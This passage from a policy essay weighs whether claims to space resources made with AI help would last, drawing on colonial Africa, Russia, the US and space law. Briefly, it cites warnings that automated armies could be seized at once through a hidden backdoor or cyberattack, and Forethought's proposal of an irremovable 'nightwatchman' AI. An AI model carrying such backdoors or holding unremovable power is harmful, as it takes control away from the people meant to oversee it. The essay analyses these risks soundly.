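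Still, a first mover can exclude people without displacing them. Other states on Earth would be the most obvious challengers. They would have better legal standing than Africans had in European eyes in 1885, because the Outer Space Treaty already gives every state access to the Moon and planets. But they would lack power, because they would find it hard to make a mine on an asteroid too expensive to keep, as Africans eventually did with colonies.

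MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that someone could take over automated forces through a hidden backdoor or a cyberattack. A human army usually mutinies a few units at a time, but thousands of identical machines could be taken over at once. A claim that they held at almost no expense could therefore be lost very quickly.

Space may also become inhabited. People may settle there, and the AI systems working there may come to have recognised interests of their own. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect society to find the question of AI interests very hard, and they note that giving every AI system a vote would give power to whichever system copied itself fastest. This is speculative, but a claim meant to last for thousands of years has to survive changes in who counts as an inhabitant.

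### Would later law uphold it?

A first mover might hope that judges would be as generous to it as they were to colonial claimants such as France at Clipperton.

A claim to the land itself is unlikely to be accepted, because under intertemporal law courts judge an old taking by the law of its own time. This rule helped the colonial powers because the law of 1885 was permissive. But the Outer Space Treaty now bans national appropriation, so a judge in 2100 could reject a claim made today without relying on any later law.

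A first mover could try to avoid the problem by claiming to own only its machines and what they produced. A state that put enough solar panels in orbit to catch most of the Sun's light could argue that it had appropriated no place, even though it had left very little light for anyone else. Latecomers would answer that the effect was the same as appropriation. No court has had to decide the question.

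The law may also change before anyone brings a case. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) argues that wealthy countries and companies are already trying to rewrite the rules so that they can privatise land and resources in space. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an early leader could use its temporary influence to shape regulation in its favour. If most governments accepted new rules under such pressure, later judges would probably apply them, much as earlier judges applied treaties between colonial powers.

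A ruling against a first mover might not achieve much either. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if the states involved have agreed to its jurisdiction. Refusing recognition hurt Southern Rhodesia because it needed foreign trade and was fighting a war at home. The same refusal might do little harm to a country that produced most of the world's output.

### How the differences from Africa add up

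| | Africa after 1885 | AI-led expansion in space | Effect on lasting acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants | Almost everywhere | None known | Makes it likelier |
| Balance of power | Several near-equal states | Possibly one state far ahead | Rivals have more to fear beforehand and less power afterwards |
| Means of holding | Soldiers, officials and local allies | Mostly machines | Makes it likelier, unless someone else gains control of the machines |
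| Law at the time | Allowed new claims | Forbids national appropriation | Makes it less likely |
| Time | Decades | Perhaps years | Unclear |

The most important difference from Africa is probably the lack of inhabitants. Neither rival powers nor judges ended colonial rule in most of Africa, and without African opposition many of the colonies might still exist. But this difference applies only off Earth, and it does not reassure a rival that fears for its own independence.

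The legal prohibition matters most early, while other countries can still act on it. By itself, it would not remove a state that had already built an industry across the asteroid belt.

The effect of speed is harder to judge. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare living through a century of technological change in ten years to everyone being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that rate, the 75 years between Leopold's claim to the Congo and its independence would correspond to seven and a half. Excluded countries would have little time to organise, and a first mover could finish its work before they had agreed on a complaint. But the first mover would also have little time to make its claim seem normal. Africans came to accept colonial borders partly because generations grew up inside them, and faster technological change would not speed up that process.

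### Russia and the United States kept most of what they took

The African colonies were not typical of all territorial expansion, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of Russia shows. Their figure of fifty-fold growth between the mid-1500s and 1900 appears to use too late a starting date. A fiftieth of the Russian Empire of 1900 is about 450,000 square kilometres, roughly what Moscow ruled in the 1460s. By the 1530s it ruled nearly 3 million, so growth from then until 1900 was closer to eightfold. That is still an enormous gain, and their argument does not depend on the exact number.

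Russia did not keep all of its empire. It sold Alaska in 1867, lost Poland and Finland after the revolution of 1917, and lost the other fourteen Soviet republics in 1991. Today's Russia has about three-quarters of the empire's land in 1900, but when the Soviet Union broke up, it had only about half of the Soviet population. Russia kept Siberia, where settlers had long outnumbered the indigenous peoples, and lost most of the places where other nations were the majority. Chechnya is an exception that Russia fought two wars to keep.

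The United States is a clearer case of settlement. Its census counted 3.9 million people in 1790 and 76 million in 1900. By then it counted only about 237,000 Native Americans, after epidemics, wars and forced removals. Later law treated them much as it treated the people of Old Calabar, though it awarded them somewhat more money. In 1877 Congress took the Black Hills from the Sioux, breaking an 1868 treaty. The Supreme Court held in 1980 that the government owed the Sioux about $17 million plus a century of interest. They refused the money because they wanted the land, which the United States kept.

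Recognition cannot explain why these takings lasted when African colonies did not, because other governments recognised French rule in Algeria as fully as Russian rule in Siberia. Settlement explains more, but only where the settlers became a majority. Algeria had about a million European settlers but roughly nine times as many Muslims, and most of the settlers left in 1962. Kazakhstan had nearly as many Russians as Kazakhs in 1989, and it still became independent.

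This pattern is grim because the most complete dispossessions were often the most secure. It also means that how long a claim lasts doesn't show whether it was justified.

Settlement does not always help the state that started it, either. Britain founded most of the colonies that became the United States, but in 1783 it had to accept their independence, and the settlers kept the land. A state that sends people into space could lose territory to its settlers in the same way. Forethought, the research group that published Davidson's essay, cites an observation that past empires could hold together when messages took up to about three months to arrive. Radio signals reach Neptune in about four hours, so distance alone would not break up an empire within the solar system. But they take more than four years to reach the nearest star, and a government on Earth could not expect to control settlers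 there. Machines would be a safer choice for the first mover if they reliably obeyed their instructions for a very long time.

### Fifty colonies are not fifty tests

About fifty African territories became independent within a few decades. As evidence of how such claims end, they are closer to one observation than to fifty, because they went through the same world wars, faced much the same colonial governments and watched each other succeed.

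The examples of Russia and the United States have a different problem. They are famous because the expansion lasted, so they cannot show how often expansion lasts.

The partition of Africa can show what is possible, for example that recognition by every major power may not protect a claim against the people it excludes. It cannot show how likely that is in a place with no inhabitants, or what the delegates' successors would have done with automated armies. Nor can anyone test how the 1880s would have gone under a treaty that banned new claims. The forecasts that follow are therefore judgements about which pressures would be strongest, and they apply only if AI produces a large lead.

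### If two leaders are nearly equal

Suppose the United States and China both develop the technology to exploit the solar system, and neither can shut the other out. They would most likely divide it, either openly or by quietly keeping to different places. Each would accept the other's share because it would not be worth fighting over. Their allies would mostly accept the division too, especially if they received a share.

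The colonial record suggests that technical cooperation would help. In the Afghan boundary talks, one of the worst deadlocks ended when both sides agreed to carry out surveys. In May 1885, weeks after the fighting at Panjdeh, Russia's boundary commissioner attended a meeting of the Royal Geographical Society in London. Two space powers could similarly share tracking data so that each could see where the other's machines were.

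The countries left out would contest the division. They could vote against it at the United Nations and refuse to recognise it or to buy what the claimed territory produced. Their strongest leverage would be anything the leaders still needed from them, such as minerals, factories, launch sites or customers. They would do best to bargain early, because the leaders might no longer need these things once they had built an industry in space.

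Such a division would probably last between the two leaders as long as they stayed at peace and roughly equal. Germany's colonies were safe from its rivals only until war began in Europe. The excluded countries would probably win some concessions but not an equal share.

### If one leader is far ahead

A country with a very large lead could start work without anyone's recognition. Allies and dependent states would accept its claim in return for protection, technology or money. The nearest rival would have the strongest reason to resist, and would do best to act before the lead became overwhelming. The rival could cut off trade, attack computer systems, sabotage launch sites or data centres, or threaten war. Nuclear weapons would make a threat of war serious even from a country with a much smaller economy.

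Sytsma simulated economic resistance by a follower that acts once the leader's income is five times its own, restricting the leader's access to advanced chips and slowing its construction of computing capacity. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of cases when AI was not speeding up its own improvement, but in only 12 per cent when it was. Acting earlier raised the 12 per cent to about a quarter. The model leaves out alliances and other political responses, so a real coalition might do better or might start a war.

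The most likely result is a dangerous period of resistance while the leader is pulling ahead. If the leader survived it, most countries would then comply for a long time, though complying is not quite the same as accepting the leader's claims. Portugal, for example, gave way to Britain's ultimatum in 1890 but reserved all its rights, and governments that comply only because they are threatened will stop when they can.

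They might never be able to. A reversal would then have to come from inside the leading country, from citizens who objected to its conduct, a faction that seized control of its machines, or settlers who wanted to govern themselves. The leader could lower the risk by giving others a fixed share that they controlled. It could be generous, since even a tenth of the Sun's output would be hundreds of millions of times what Earth receives.

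### If the first mover takes land or sea on Earth

Taking inhabited land would recreate most of the problems that made African colonies hard to keep. The inhabitants would resist, and the state that had lost the territory would demand it back. Other governments could impose sanctions, send weapons and refuse to recognise the change. They would have much firmer legal grounds than anyone had in 1885, because international law now forbids conquest everywhere and recognises a right to self-determination.

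A few governments might accept the seizure for their own reasons. Goettlich observes that the United States has become less firm in refusing to recognise conquered territory, and thinks recent wars are more likely to change how states apply the rule than to destroy it. Automated police and surveillance might also let a conqueror hold a hostile population more cheaply than any colonial government could have. This is the claim others would be least likely to accept, but it could still last a long time.

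The open ocean is different because nobody lives there. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leader could cover parts of the high seas with solar farms, and that others would find them hard to remove even if their legality was in doubt. They calculate that sunlight falling on less than 2 per cent of the oceans would supply a hundred times the energy the world now uses.

Unlike an asteroid, the high seas are within reach of any country with a ship. Fishing fleets, shipping companies and nearby coastal states would complain, and other countries could build their own farms nearby. Governments would probably tolerate this use of the sea if they could do the same, but resist any attempt to keep them out. Most probably, countries would reach many working arrangements without generally agreeing that anyone owns the water.

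### Would an agreement in advance help?

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that clear rules would make other countries more likely to stop an exclusive grab while they still could. A government that is unsure whether a rival has broken the law may wait for more evidence, and in Sytsma's simulations waiting led to worse outcomes. A plain prohibition lets all governments recognize a violation at the same time. The delegates at Berlin set no comparable prohibition, so a power that was slow to govern its new coast had not clearly broken any rule.

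80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, written for people choosing careers, argues that governments would find the most distant questions the easiest to settle, because they care little about gains that lie centuries away and so could be fair about other star systems and earn some goodwill by it. It acknowledges that experience may not bear this out. Uncertainty about who will lead would also help, because a country that might come second has a reason to want protection for whoever does.

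The record of space agreements is discouraging. The main space powers stayed out of the Moon Agreement, and China and Russia are now gathering partners around a planned lunar station to rival the Artemis group. A country far enough ahead could leave a treaty that constrained it. Worse, if its claim were clearly illegal, a frightened rival would have a respectable reason to attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse welcome early intervention, but the two countries concerned might find it hard to distinguish from the start of a war.

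An agreement could also make the race worse if governments promised to respect the claims of whoever arrived first, because that would reward speed, as the suzerainty principle did in Africa. An agreement that fixed each country's share beforehand would remove most of the reason to hurry.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends, but does not predict, that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as giving the world time to prepare. Ten more years would leave time to negotiate over space, but the plan needs the two most likely first movers to cooperate before either has a decisive lead.

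Beyond the solar system, even a good treaty would be almost impossible to enforce from Earth. Forethought points out that if someone conquered an occupied galaxy, its neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years, and each would prefer to leave the response to others. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a "nightwatchman", an AI system stronger than anything else in the colony. The nightwatchman would stop the colonists from seizing what belonged to others and from launching any new probe without a copy of it.

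This would solve the problem of distance by sending enforcement with the settlers, but it would also create a power that nobody could remove. Forethought acknowledges that a mistake in the rules could become permanent, and that a flaw shared by every copy could endanger all the colonies at once. It would probably oppose the idea if engineers could not guarantee that the system would enforce only a short list of rules. Whoever wrote that list would be deciding what distant settlers could do without consulting them, because they would not yet exist.
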